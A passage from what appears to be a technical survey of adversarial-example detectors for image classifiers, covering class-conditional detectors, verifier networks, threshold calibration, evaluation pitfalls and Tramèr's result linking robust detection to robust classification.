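The training objective does not include the classifier, so the same detectors could check a different classifier with the same classes. Yin and colleagues started with an objective limited to altered images that the classifier assigned to class $k$, but this restriction made the worst change harder to find. Removing it gives the attack more options, so the loss cannot fall, and a detector with a low loss on the unrestricted problem also has a low loss on the original one. However, the dog detector must then also learn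 to reject altered cats that the classifier would never have labelled "dog", which makes its task harder than necessary.

The method assumes that every input is either a clean member of its assigned class or an altered member of another class. A clean image of a cat that the classifier labels a dog is neither. But the attacker in training may leave an image unchanged, so the dog detector's loss on a clean cat image is at most its loss on the worst altered version of that image. The detector should therefore reject many of these ordinary mistakes too.

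The method is meant to withstand attacks that take the detectors into account. Strong detectors force these attacks to make larger changes to succeed. Yin and colleagues report that their best models raised the mean $L_2$ distortion from the previous best of 3.68 to 5.65 on MNIST, and from 1.1 to 1.5 on CIFAR-10. These figures measure the size of the changes, so they cannot be compared with the detection rates of other methods.

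Yin and colleagues also describe a version without a separate classifier. It runs all the detectors, assigns the class with the highest output, and rejects the input if that output is too low. Like the nearest-class distance in the Mahalanobis detector, this score measures only whether the input fits at least one class. If an altered image of a cat passes because the cat detector still gives the highest output, it gets the correct label. To cause an error, the attacker has to make another detector's output both higher than the cat detector's and high enough to pass.

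### Learning a ratio without learning a density

A perfect detector of this kind computes a ratio of two densities. Let $r_k(x)$ be the density of the altered images from other classes that the detector trains on. Since the two terms of the objective have equal weight, the best possible output satisfies

$$\log\frac{d_k(x)}{1-d_k(x)}=\log\frac{p(x|k)}{r_k(x)}.$$

Variation that affects both densities equally cancels out, as it did when we divided the class density by the global density, but here the network learns the ratio directly. Subtracting the log-likelihoods of two separately fitted generative models gives a small difference between two numbers in the thousands, and modest errors in either model can be larger than that difference. A binary classifier does not have to estimate either number, so it can work on raw pixels without a good model of how photographs vary.

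Yin and colleagues go further and treat each detector as a model of the class density itself, with an unknown constant:

$$p(x|k)=\frac{e^{z_k(x)}}{Z_k},\qquad z_k(x)=\log\frac{d_k(x)}{1-d_k(x)}.$$

They found that changing an image to raise $d_k$ makes visual features of class $k$ appear, and sometimes produces a valid member of that class. This is good evidence that the detectors learn what the classes look like as well as the traces attacks leave. It is weaker evidence that the detectors measure density, because by the previous formula $e^{z_k(x)}$ equals $p(x|k)/r_k(x)$, which is proportional to the class density only where $r_k$ is constant.

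### A verifier with a probability for every class

Training a detector for each class becomes expensive when there are many classes, especially as every one needs its own attacks. *Learning to Verify* uses a single second network, called the verifier, which gives a probability to each class. If the classifier assigns class $a$ and the verifier gives that class probability $V_a(x)$, the anomaly score is

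$$A(x)=1-V_a(x).$$

Suppose the classifier labels an altered image of a cat "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.03, so the score is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. The score can also show low confidence when the two networks agree on the label. If the verifier also ranks "dog" first, but with a probability of only 0.4, the score is 0.6, whereas a test that only compared the two labels would not flag the image.

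The verifier starts as a copy of the trained classifier, which then stays fixed. For each training image $x$ with true class $y$, the procedure picks a wrong class $r$ and uses seven steps of PGD to look for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$-\log F_r(x')+\log V_y(x')+0.05\,G_r(x'),$$

where $F$ gives the classifier's probabilities. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255. The first term rewards changes that make the classifier choose $r$, and the second rewards changes that make the verifier lose the true class. $G_r$ is a penalty for activations, the outputs of the classifier's internal units, that do not resemble those of a clean member of class $r$.

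The verifier then learns to give $x'$ its original label. Apart from a slight softening of the labels, its loss is

$$-\log V_y(x)-1.5\log V_y(x')+0.5\,D_{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,V(x)\big).$$

The last term keeps the detector's probabilities on clean images close to the original classifier's. The training in effect produces a robust classifier, but the system uses it only to check the labels that the original classifier assigns.

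### What the class signatures do

The penalty $G_r$ uses a signature for each class that describes how the classifier's late layers normally respond to images of that class. To build the signature for "dog", the procedure collects activations from eight late layers for clean dog images and for images that an attack has made the classifier label "dog". It selects up to 256 activations that best separate the two groups, then records the median and typical spread of each one across the clean dog images.

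The distance from an image to the signature of class $c$ is

$$\frac1K\sum_{j\in I_c}h\!\left(\frac{a_j(x)-\mu_{cj}}{\rho_{cj}}\right),$$

where $I_c$ is the set of $K$ selected activations, $a_j(x)$ is the value of one of them, and $\mu_{cj}$ and $\rho_{cj}$ are its median and spread. The function $h$ grows with the square of small deviations but only in proportion to large ones, so a single extreme value cannot dominate. The penalty depends on this distance and on how it compares with the distances to other classes, much as ADA and JTLA compare the assigned class with its rivals.

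Here, though, the attack uses the signatures to alter cat images so that their activations in the classifier resemble those of dogs. The verifier therefore cannot rely on obvious differences in those activations. After training, the verifier's weights reflect these examples, so the finished system needs no signatures. It checks an image by running each network once.

The signatures may not be worth using even in training. A version of the verifier trained without them had a higher AUC in every comparison under attack, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. But using signatures made the verifier more accurate on clean images, especially on CIFAR-10.

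### The verifier on clean images

*Learning to Verify* tests only attacks that take account of the verifier. An attacker who knows about the verifier can always ignore it, so under the same limits a well-designed aware attack should do at least as well as an unaware one. The published detection rates should therefore understate how often the verifier would detect unaware attacks, but the experiments do not show by how much.

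Results on clean images do get worse. The table shows percentages averaged over three training runs. STL-10 is a set of larger colour photographs in ten classes.

| | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier accuracy | 93.4 | 96.1 | 73.4 |
| Verifier accuracy | 85.7 | 93.2 | 68.3 |
| Clean images rejected | 5.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's accuracy is 7.7 percentage points higher than the verifier's, so the two must disagree on at least 7.7% of clean images. Rejecting every disagreement would therefore cause too many false alarms. To reject only 5.6% of clean images, the system has to accept at least 2% of them despite a disagreement. It will also accept some altered images this way. The thresholds, which differ by assigned class, set how much disagreement is allowed.

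### Comparing two networks without using the label

*A Statistical Method for Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Attack Detection with Compressive Sensing Comparison* (Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas, 2025) pairs an ordinary network with a copy retrained on compressed images, rather than with a second network that checks the assigned class. The copy receives each input after JPEG2000 compression, which discards fine detail, including part of the attack. After an FGSM attack on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network labelled 62.72% of images correctly and the copy 81.59%.

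For each class and network, the method first builds an "identity" from clean images. It draws two groups of images from the class and divides one into small subsets. It measures how far each subset's average penultimate-layer features are from the other group's average, then swaps the groups and measures again. The Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one list tend to be larger than those in another, turns the two lists of distances into a p-value. The distribution of p-values over 50 repetitions of this procedure is the class's identity.

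To test an input, the method makes noisy copies of it and compares them with clean images of every class in a similar way. This gives each network a list of distances, one for each class identity. If $u$ is the ordinary network's list and $v$ is the other network's, the score is

$$\|u-v\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_c(u_c-v_c)^2}.$$

The score uses models of every class, but it does not take into account which class was assigned. It measures whether compression changes how the input relates to the classes as a whole. If an attack survives compression and moves both networks towards "dog" by the same amount, the score stays low even though the label is wrong.

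Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas tested their detector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and 50 ImageNet classes, using seven attacks that didn't take the detector into account. It detected between 97% and 100% of the altered images in every case. These figures probably include many failed attacks, because the researchers altered every test image and counted how many the detector flagged. On CIFAR-10 it flagged all the FGSM images, although the classifier still labelled most FGSM images correctly in the accuracy test above. If both tests used the same attack strength, the detector was responding to the alteration whether or not the label was wrong.

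Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas set the threshold so that every clean test image passed. A threshold just above the highest of 10,000 clean scores should reject only about one new clean image in 10,000, if the 10,000 images played no part in building the detector. The published algorithm uses test images to build the class identities, though the description of the experiment mentions only training images. New clean images might therefore score higher than the test images did. They also looked at results on attacked images when they chose the threshold, so a separate set of clean and attacked images would give a fairer measure of the detector's accuracy.

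### Response profiles of vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP places images and text in the same space, so that a photograph lies close to a description that fits it. To classify an image, the model compares it with prompts such as "a photo of a dog" and assigns the class whose prompt is closest. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), who also wrote *Learning to Verify*, use a different set of prompts to detect attacks on such models.

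Their detector compares the image with 70 general prompts in seven groups: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. It summarises the similarities in 43 numbers, which include:

- the average and highest similarity in each group
- how consistently the image matches prompts with related meanings
- how far the similarities in the two strongest groups are from those of clean images
- how much the similarities change after a slight shift, blur or change of contrast

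A small neural network, trained on clean and attacked images, turns these numbers into a score.

The score does not depend on the assigned class. The class prompts serve only to classify images and generate attacks, and one network scores every image. The image determines which two groups are strongest. Adding the assigned class might not help much, because the label and the profile come from the same representation of the image. If an attack moves a cat's representation close to "a photo of a truck", the similarities to vehicle prompts will probably rise too, making the wrong label look correct.

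In a test on CIFAR-10 against PGD, a detector using only the basic group statistics caught 74% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Adding measurements of stability under slight transformations raised this to 88%, and using the full set of measurements raised it to 93%. The detector has to process four versions of each image, which took 29 milliseconds, compared with 6 for a simple check of the classifier's confidence.

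With ViT-B/16, one of the three models tested, that simple check had a higher AUC than the full detector on four of the five attacks on Tiny-ImageNet. On STL-10, the full detector was clearly better against all five.

### Dependence on the training attacks

All the detectors in this section except Wimalasuriya and Tragoudas's learn from attacked images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how much the choice of attack matters by training their detector either on the attack it would face or on PGD alone. The table gives the AUCs for ViT-B/16, first with training on the attack faced and then with training on PGD. MI-FGSM applies FGSM repeatedly with momentum, Flow bends the image instead of changing pixel values separately, and AutoAttack combines several strong attacks. None of these attacks was adapted to the detector.

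| Attack | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 0.996 / 0.904 | 0.982 / 0.934 | 0.995 / 0.987 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.986 / 0.951 | 0.970 / 0.941 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
| Flow | 0.999 / 0.966 | 0.995 / 0.923 | 0.997 / 0.966 |
| AutoAttack | 0.990 / 0.978 | 0.994 / 0.985 | 0.999 / 0.998 |

The detector generally transfers well, but the losses are larger than they look. Against CW on CIFAR-10, the chance that a random clean image scores higher than a random attacked one rises from 0.4% to 9.6%.

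GAT and the verifier should depend less on the attack algorithm, because they train against the worst change that PGD can find within a limit. If PGD comes close to the true worst case, other attacks within that limit should do no better. The limit matters more than the algorithm. *Learning to Verify* trained its verifier with changes of up to 8/255 per value, and the verifier performed about equally well against three attacks under that limit. Against a CW-style attack with an $L_2$ limit of 3.0, the verifier detected under 3% of examples on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but 62% on STL-10, at a false positive rate of about 5%.

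Image size may explain this difference. The training limit allows an $L_2$ distance of only 1.7 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the CW-style attack could make much larger changes than any in training. At the full STL-10 resolution of 96 by 96 pixels, the training limit allows 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 is comparatively strict.

### When both networks make the same mistake

A verifier helps only when it rejects a wrong label. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* starts from the classifier's weights, trains on images that the classifier also used, and has a loss term that keeps the two models close on clean inputs. If the classifier labels an unusual clean image of a cat as a dog, the verifier may well make the same mistake, and the system will accept the label.

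Training on attacked images makes the two networks differ under attack. Without it, the verifier's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010 against an attack on both networks, meaning that attacked images almost always scored as more normal than clean ones. The detectors in GAT do not start from the classifier's weights, so they may share fewer of its errors. But they still learn from the same kind of labelled photographs. If most of the dogs in those photographs are on grass, both the classifier and the dog detector may learn to treat grass as evidence of a dog.

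A builder can measure this overlap by giving the verifier the clean test images that the classifier gets wrong and counting how many it accepts. Starting the verifier from different random weights, or using another type of network, might reduce the overlap, but *Learning to Verify* did not test either change.

### Inputs unlike any clean data

The ratio that makes these detectors easier to train also removes the protection that a density gives against strange inputs. In the earlier example with classes centred on −3 and 3, suppose an attacker can move an input by up to 0.5. The worst altered members of the first class are then centred on −2.5, and the best detector for the second class has

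$$\log\frac{d_2(x)}{1-d_2(x)}=5.5x-1.375.$$

For the altered input at −2.5, this is −15.1, so the detector rejects it with near certainty. For a typical member of the second class, at 3, it is 15.1. For the input at 8.5, which resembles no clean data and which both density tests rejected, it is 45.4, so the detector is more confident about this input than about a typical member of the class.

A verifier can fail in the same way. Its probabilities must add up to 1, even for a picture of something that belongs to none of the classes. If the classifier labels a picture of a sofa "dog" and the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.98, the score is only 0.02 and the picture passes. The detectors in GAT can all give low outputs because their outputs need not add up to 1, but they are not trained to do so for a sofa. Yin and colleagues note that, under their density interpretation, the system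 could in principle reject any input outside the class, though they concentrate on altered members of other classes.

*Learning to Verify* did not test its verifier on such pictures. A system that may receive them needs a separate test, such as one that measures the distance from the input's features to the nearest class and compares it with its own threshold.

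## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A builder needs only clean data to set a detector's threshold. Testing the detector takes more care, because the results depend on which attacks the builder tries, how rare attacks are in practice and how much the attacker knows.

### One threshold for all classes, or one for each

Suppose a classifier labels half of all clean images "cat" and half "dog", and a detector's scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 in both classes. The standard deviation is 1 for images labelled "cat" and 2 for those labelled "dog". To reject 5% of all clean images with a single threshold $t$, we need

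$$\tfrac12\big[1-\Phi(t)\big]+\tfrac12\big[1-\Phi(t/2)\big]=0.05,$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. The solution is about 2.61. This threshold rejects about 0.45% of the clean images labelled "cat" and 9.55% of those labelled "dog", so someone who sends only dog photographs gets nearly twice the intended share of false alarms.

*Learning to Verify* sets a separate threshold for each assigned class, at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean calibration images that the classifier assigns to that class. In the example, the thresholds would be 1.64 for "cat" and 3.29 for "dog", and each would reject 5% of the clean images assigned to its class.

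Equal false positive rates do not give equal detection rates. The table shows an example in which an attack raises the average score by 3 in both classes without changing the spread.

| Assigned class | False positives, one threshold | Detection, one threshold | False positives, separate thresholds | Detection, separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.45% | 65% | 5% | 91% |
| Dog | 9.55% | 58% | 5% | 44% |

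Separate thresholds raise the average detection rate from 61% to 68% against an attacker who picks the class at random, but lower the rate from 58% to 44% against one who always aims for "dog". A builder should therefore measure the detection and false alarm rates for every assigned class, and may want to accept more false alarms in the classes where a wrong label would do the most harm.

The verifier's results allow a rough comparison, on real images, between separate thresholds for each class and a single threshold. With separate thresholds, the verifier caught 42.8% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10. Its ROC curve, which presumably uses one threshold for every class, gives 38.8% at a false positive rate of 5%. The separate thresholds also rejected slightly more clean images (5.6%), which explains part of the difference. On SVHN and STL-10, the difference in detection was under two percentage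 points.

Computing p-values within each class has the same effect as setting a separate threshold for each class. In the example, rejecting every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives the thresholds 1.64 and 3.29. JTLA also computes p-values by class, but then applies one threshold to a ratio of two combined values. That ratio may vary more in some classes than in others, so JTLA's false positive rate needs checking in each class.

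### How much clean data a threshold needs

To keep calibration separate from fitting, *Learning to Verify* reserves 15% of the training images for setting thresholds, which leaves about 750 per class on CIFAR-10. If a threshold rejects 5% of $n$ calibration images, its false positive rate on new images has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times0.95}{n}}.$$

This is 0.8 percentage points with 750 images and 2.5 points with 75, the number that the same split would leave for each class of CIFAR-100.

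When a class has fewer than 20 calibration images, the method uses the 95th percentile of the scores for all classes together. Even 20 images give an unreliable threshold. If the builder sets the threshold at the highest of 20 clean scores, a new clean image has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of exceeding it, averaged over possible calibration sets. But there is a chance of $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, that more than 10% of the class's clean images will score above the threshold.

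Lower false positive rates require much more data. A threshold set at the highest score among $n$ clean calibration images has an average false positive rate of $1/(n+1)$. A rate of 0.1% therefore requires 999 images per class, or almost a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With fewer images, a builder could pool similar classes, or rescale each class's scores by their median and spread and set one threshold for all classes. Rescaling works only if extreme scores are then about equally common in every class.

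### When attacks are rare

If a share $r$ of all inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{rD}{rD+(1-r)f},$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and the detector catches 95% of attacks. In a million inputs, there are 100 attacks and the detector catches 95 of them. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also flags 49,995 clean inputs, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are real.

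| False positive rate | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

The table overstates the detector's performance, because a stricter threshold would normally lower the detection rate. The verifier in *Learning to Verify* detects 38.8% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%, but 21.5% at 1%.

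Testing on similar numbers of clean and attacked images can hide this problem. With equal numbers, 95% of the alarms in the first row would be real. The ROC curve does not depend on the proportion of attacked images. Raghuram and colleagues report average precision and the area under the ROC curve at low false positive rates. They leave out the full area because it tends to look too optimistic when anomalies are very rare.

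Whether it is acceptable for only 0.2% of alarms to be attacks depends on what follows an alarm. Asking a user for another photograph takes little effort, but reviewing 50,000 images by hand to find 95 attacks takes a lot. Grouping alarms by sender can help. At a false positive rate of 5%, an honest user who sends 20 images should trigger one alarm on average, while an attacker who sends 20 altered images should trigger about 19. If the alarms are independent, the chance that the honest user triggers ten or more is about 1 in 90 million. In practice, an honest user's images may all come from the same noisy camera, so ten or more false alarms will be more common than this.

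### Checking a published evaluation

A reader can use this list before relying on a published detection rate:

- The attacks should be new to the detector, and the designers should not have used them to choose a layer, a setting or the threshold.
- The tests should include both low-confidence and high-confidence attacks, which can leave an image's features in different places.
- The results should cover several sizes of change and give the attack's success rate at each. The share of attempts that both fool the classifier and escape detection is the most useful single figure.
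- The detection rate should be available at a false positive rate that the system could tolerate, with enough clean images to measure it. In a test with 2,000 clean images, a rate of 1% means just 20 images.
- The clean images should include those that the classifier gets wrong.
- A global detector should be among the baselines, using the same features and the same type of model.

Leaving out clean images that the classifier gets wrong can make a detector's false positive rate look much lower than it is. Wang and colleagues used only correctly classified test images as their clean set, which excludes 39% of clean images on Tiny-ImageNet. If a detector rejected 5% of the correctly classified images and 30% of the others, its false positive rate on all clean images would be about 15%, three times the reported 5%.

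Some of these extra alarms are useful, though. In the CIFAR-10 test where ADA flagged 15.9% of misclassified clean images and 8.5% of clean images overall, about a fifth of its false alarms stopped a wrong label. An evaluation should therefore report the false positive rate separately for correctly classified and misclassified images.

Only the last item on the list measures how much the assigned class adds to detection. With Gaussian features, for example, a researcher can score the same images by their distance to the assigned class, to the nearest class and to the centre of all the data. If the three scores detect attacks equally well, the advantage over other published detectors comes from the features or the type of model.

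### Attackers who know about the detector

Researchers working mainly to defeat detectors have broken many published designs. The papers that introduce detectors often report better results, but they differ in what the attacker knew and what the researchers measured. In the table below, the error rates for JTLA come from *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021), and the other results come from the papers that introduced the detectors.

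| Detector and data | What the attacker knew | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA, CIFAR-10 | Classifier, detector and threshold | 14% | At most about 25% of attempts fooled the classifier and escaped detection |
| AC-GAN discriminator, CIFAR-10 | Everything | 14% | Every image escaped when the size of the change had no limit |
| JTLA, CIFAR-10, $L_2$ up to 4 | Classifier and part of the detector | Up to 20% | At most 19% of attacks escaped |
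| JTLA, MNIST, $L_2$ up to 8.9 | Classifier and part of the detector | Up to 20% | At most 5% of attacks escaped |
| Verifier, CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per value | Everything | 5.6% | 57% of successful attacks escaped |
| Verifier, CIFAR-10, $L_2$ up to 3 | Everything | 5.6% | 96% of successful attacks escaped |

JTLA appears to do best, but it was tested against the attacker who knew the least. Raghuram and colleagues assumed, for example, that the attacker might not know the threshold or which layers the detector used. Tramèr also points out that the limit of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. Within that limit, an attacker could often turn a "4" into a real "9", which no detector should reject. An attack that still fails 95% of the time must be far from the strongest possible.

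Miller and colleagues found that knowing about ADA helped the attacker only a little. In their earlier test, 19% of CW examples made without this knowledge escaped detection, at a false positive rate of 12%. But the attack in the later test may also have been weak. With changes of $L_2$ size 2.5, it fooled the classifier on fewer than 40% of attempts, whether or not ADA detected the altered image. The attacks in *Learning to Verify* fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier at least 96% of the time while trying to evade a detector, some with changes no larger than 1.7.

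The results for ADA and the verifier are also measured differently. ADA's 25% is a share of all attempts, including those that failed to fool the classifier, while the verifier's 57% is a share of successful attacks only. Among the images that fooled the classifier at size 2.5, more than 40% escaped ADA, which is closer to the verifier's result. ADA also rejected more than twice as many clean images as the verifier did.

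Wang and colleagues tested the AC-GAN detector by attacking 1,000 correctly classified images. With no limit on the size of the change, every image could be put in the attacker's chosen class and still pass the detector. This does not show that the detector is weak, because an unlimited change can turn a picture of a cat into a genuine picture of a dog. More informatively, the attacker needed a larger change to defeat both the classifier and the detector than to fool the classifier alone. For changes of the same size, defeating both also took more optimisation steps. When the attacker did not know about the detector, almost no attacks escaped detection at any size tested.

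The verifier did much better than simpler detectors under the same limit of 8/255. *Learning to Verify* directly attacked four of the simpler detectors, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance and one based on the classifier's confidence. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, 97% to 100% of successful attacks escaped these four, compared with 51% to 58% for the verifier. However, the verifier caught almost no attacks under the $L_2$ limit on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

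Zhou and colleagues report that USAD, their detector for batches of inputs, remains robust against an attack designed to evade it, apart from the loss in small batches mentioned earlier. Their result does not apply to single inputs. An attacker who needs only one wrong label can hide the altered image among clean ones, and USAD already did much worse when a fifth of the batch was adversarial.

### How a robust detector becomes a robust classifier

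Testing a detector against one attack does not show that it would withstand a stronger one. Tramèr proved that any robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier, which helps in judging whether a claim of robustness is plausible.

A system made up of a classifier and a detector is robust on a clean photograph of a cat, $x$, up to a distance $\epsilon$ if it meets two conditions. It must accept $x$ and label it "cat", and it must either reject or label "cat" each altered version within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything.

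From this system, Tramèr builds a classifier that always gives an answer:

1. Run the system on the new image. If it accepts the image, output its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search every image within $\epsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that one.
3. If there is no such image, output a class at random.

Suppose an attacker moves the cat photograph by at most $\epsilon/2$, to $x'$. If the system accepts $x'$, it must label it "cat", because $x'$ is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $x'$, the search in step 2 will find an acceptable image, because the original photograph is itself within $\epsilon/2$ of $x'$. The search might find some other image $x''$ first, but that image cannot be far from the original:

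$$d(x,x'')\ \le\ d(x,x')+d(x',x'')\ \le\ \frac{\epsilon}{2}+\frac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon.$$

The system accepts $x''$, so it must label it "cat" too. The new classifier is therefore correct on every altered version within $\epsilon/2$. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 covers a region with thousands of dimensions, so nobody could run this classifier on real photographs. However, it needs no additional training data and is at least as accurate as the original system on clean images.

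Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$, a detector can search the same distance around each input and reject the input if any image there gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an altered cat as a "dog" within $\epsilon$ of the original. The image halfway between the two would be within $\epsilon/2$ of both, so the classifier would have to label it both "dog" and "cat". The detector loses some clean accuracy because it rejects any clean image within $\epsilon/2$ of a change of label.

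### What the published results would imply

To apply the theorem, Tramèr estimates a system's robust accuracy, the share of images on which it is robust, from its published error rates:

$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \ge\ 1-(\text{false positive rate}+\text{share of attacks missed}+\text{clean error}).$$

For JTLA on CIFAR-10, this gives $1-(0.20+0.19+0.05)=56\%$ for changes of $L_2$ size up to 4. If this held against every attack, a classifier with 56% robust accuracy for changes up to 2 would exist. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

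Of the 14 detectors Tramèr examined, 12 would imply classifiers much better than the best available at the time. The table shows the implied accuracy on CIFAR-10 for several detectors discussed earlier. "Kernel density" there means the combination of kernel density and uncertainty that Feinman and colleagues tested.

| Detector | Largest change in the detector's test | Implied classifier accuracy at half that size | Best known classifier at half that size |
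|---|---|---|---|
| ADA | $L_2$, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| JTLA | $L_2$, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| GAT | $L_2$, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Kernel density | $L_2$, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis | $L_\infty$, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Li and colleagues | $L_\infty$, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| Roth's noise test | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

ADA's figure may be too high. It seems to subtract only the 25% of attempts that succeeded in the detector-aware test, and not the 14% of clean images that ADA rejected or the 10.5% that the classifier got wrong. Subtracting these as well leaves about 50%, still far more than 30%.

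A detection result that implies a more robust classifier than the best one known could still be correct, because a classifier with unlimited time to search might outperform any that we can run. Tramèr doubts this explanation for two reasons. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, so current classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only when it labels an image, while its detector is trained in the ordinary way. The simpler explanation is that the detectors' designers did not find the strongest attacks.

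The comparison is less fair to papers that make no claim about detector-aware attacks. Tramèr treats a detector's success against a fixed set of attacks as an estimate of its success against all attacks. A designer who assumes that the attacker knows only the classifier has not claimed success against all attacks, and the theorem does not contradict results under that assumption.

### Choosing the class that fits best

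A class-conditional detector can become a classifier without the impossible search. Let $A(x,c)$ be its anomaly score for image $x$ with label $c$, calibrated so that one threshold $t$ suits every class. The classifier simply picks the class with the lowest score. It gives the right answer for every altered version $x'$ of a cat within $\epsilon$ if

$$A(x',\text{cat})<t\quad\text{and}\quad A(x',c)\ge t\ \text{ for every other class } c.$$

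The first condition, which is half of the hypothesis behind ADA and JTLA, means that the detector still treats the altered image as a typical cat. The second condition means that the detector rejects every wrong label, as it must if the attacker can make the original classifier output any of them.

If that hypothesis held against every attack up to $\epsilon$, picking the best-fitting class would give a classifier that is robust up to the full distance $\epsilon$, twice as far as in Tramèr's theorem, and needs only one score per class. Robust classifiers have been hard to build, which is a reason to doubt that the hypothesis holds so widely.

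A detector can succeed where this classifier fails if the altered image fits no class. Suppose an altered image of a cat has p-values of 0.001 for "dog", 0.0004 for "cat" and less for every other class. The detector correctly rejects the label "dog", but the classifier still chooses it because "dog" fits best. In such cases detection is easier than classification. But a global detector can also catch these images, since they are unusual for every class. The images that only a class-conditional detector can catch still look like cats, so picking the best-fitting class usually recovers the right label too.

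Wang and colleagues used this rule to correct labels with the AC-GAN's discriminator and got the 83% accuracy on caught CW examples reported earlier. The attacker had ignored the discriminator, so this figure is not evidence of robustness. An attacker who knows about the discriminator has to raise the probability it gives to "dog". Once this passes 50%, the discriminator also classifies the cat as a dog.

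Researchers could test a class-conditional detector by attacking the rule that assigns each image to the class whose model fits it best. If small changes to an image of a cat make it fit "dog" better than "cat", the detector is unlikely to withstand an attack that targets it. This result would not be conclusive, because the image might still fit "dog" too poorly to pass the detector's threshold.

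### What an option to reject can gain

Tramèr concludes that giving a classifier the option to reject inputs does little for robustness. A defender could reply that a detector attackers can evade is still useful if it makes them work harder or change the image more.

Certified defences, which come with a proof covering every change up to a given size, show how large the gain might be. Tramèr compares a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), both on CIFAR-10.

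| Limit on the change | Certified accuracy, classifier | Certified accuracy, with an option to reject |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | Not reported |
| 8/255 | 33% | 37% |
| 16/255 | Not reported | 32% |

Rejection let the defence withstand changes about twice as large with nearly the same accuracy, as the theorem would suggest. At the same limit of 8/255, rejection raised accuracy by only four percentage points.

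A certified classifier can also act as a detector by rejecting every input it cannot certify. This approximates the converse construction without the exhaustive search. With the classifier in the table and a certificate for 4/255, the system would be robust to changes of up to 8/255, but it would reject or mislabel 61% of clean images, which is too many for most uses.

An attacker needs little extra computing time in absolute terms. Miller and colleagues took an average of 0.72 seconds to make each CW example on CIFAR-10, over 600 times as long as ADA took to check an image. At that speed, one attacker could still make 10,000 examples in two hours. Having to change the image more is a more serious obstacle if people look at the images or if another detector responds to the size of the change.

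*Learning to Verify* gives the most direct evidence on pairing an ordinary classifier with a robust one. In the CIFAR-10 comparison described earlier, the share of successful attacks that went undetected fell from 99.8% to 53.8% when the verifier was trained on attacked images.

This result also passes Tramèr's plausibility test. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary classifier mislabels 6.6% of clean images, the verifier rejects 5.6%, and 57.2% of successful attacks escape detection, which gives a robust accuracy of at least 31% for changes up to 8/255. The implied classifier would have 31% robust accuracy at 4/255, well below the roughly 79% of the best known classifier. Given unlimited computing time, Tramèr's converse would turn the best known classifier into a detector with about 79% robust accuracy at 8/255, which suggests that much better detectors are possible in principle.

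Together, the ordinary classifier and the robust verifier accept and correctly label at least 87.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85.7% for the verifier alone. *Learning to Verify* did not try replacing the ordinary classifier with a robust one. An attacker would then have to fool two robust networks at once, but the system would be less accurate on clean images.
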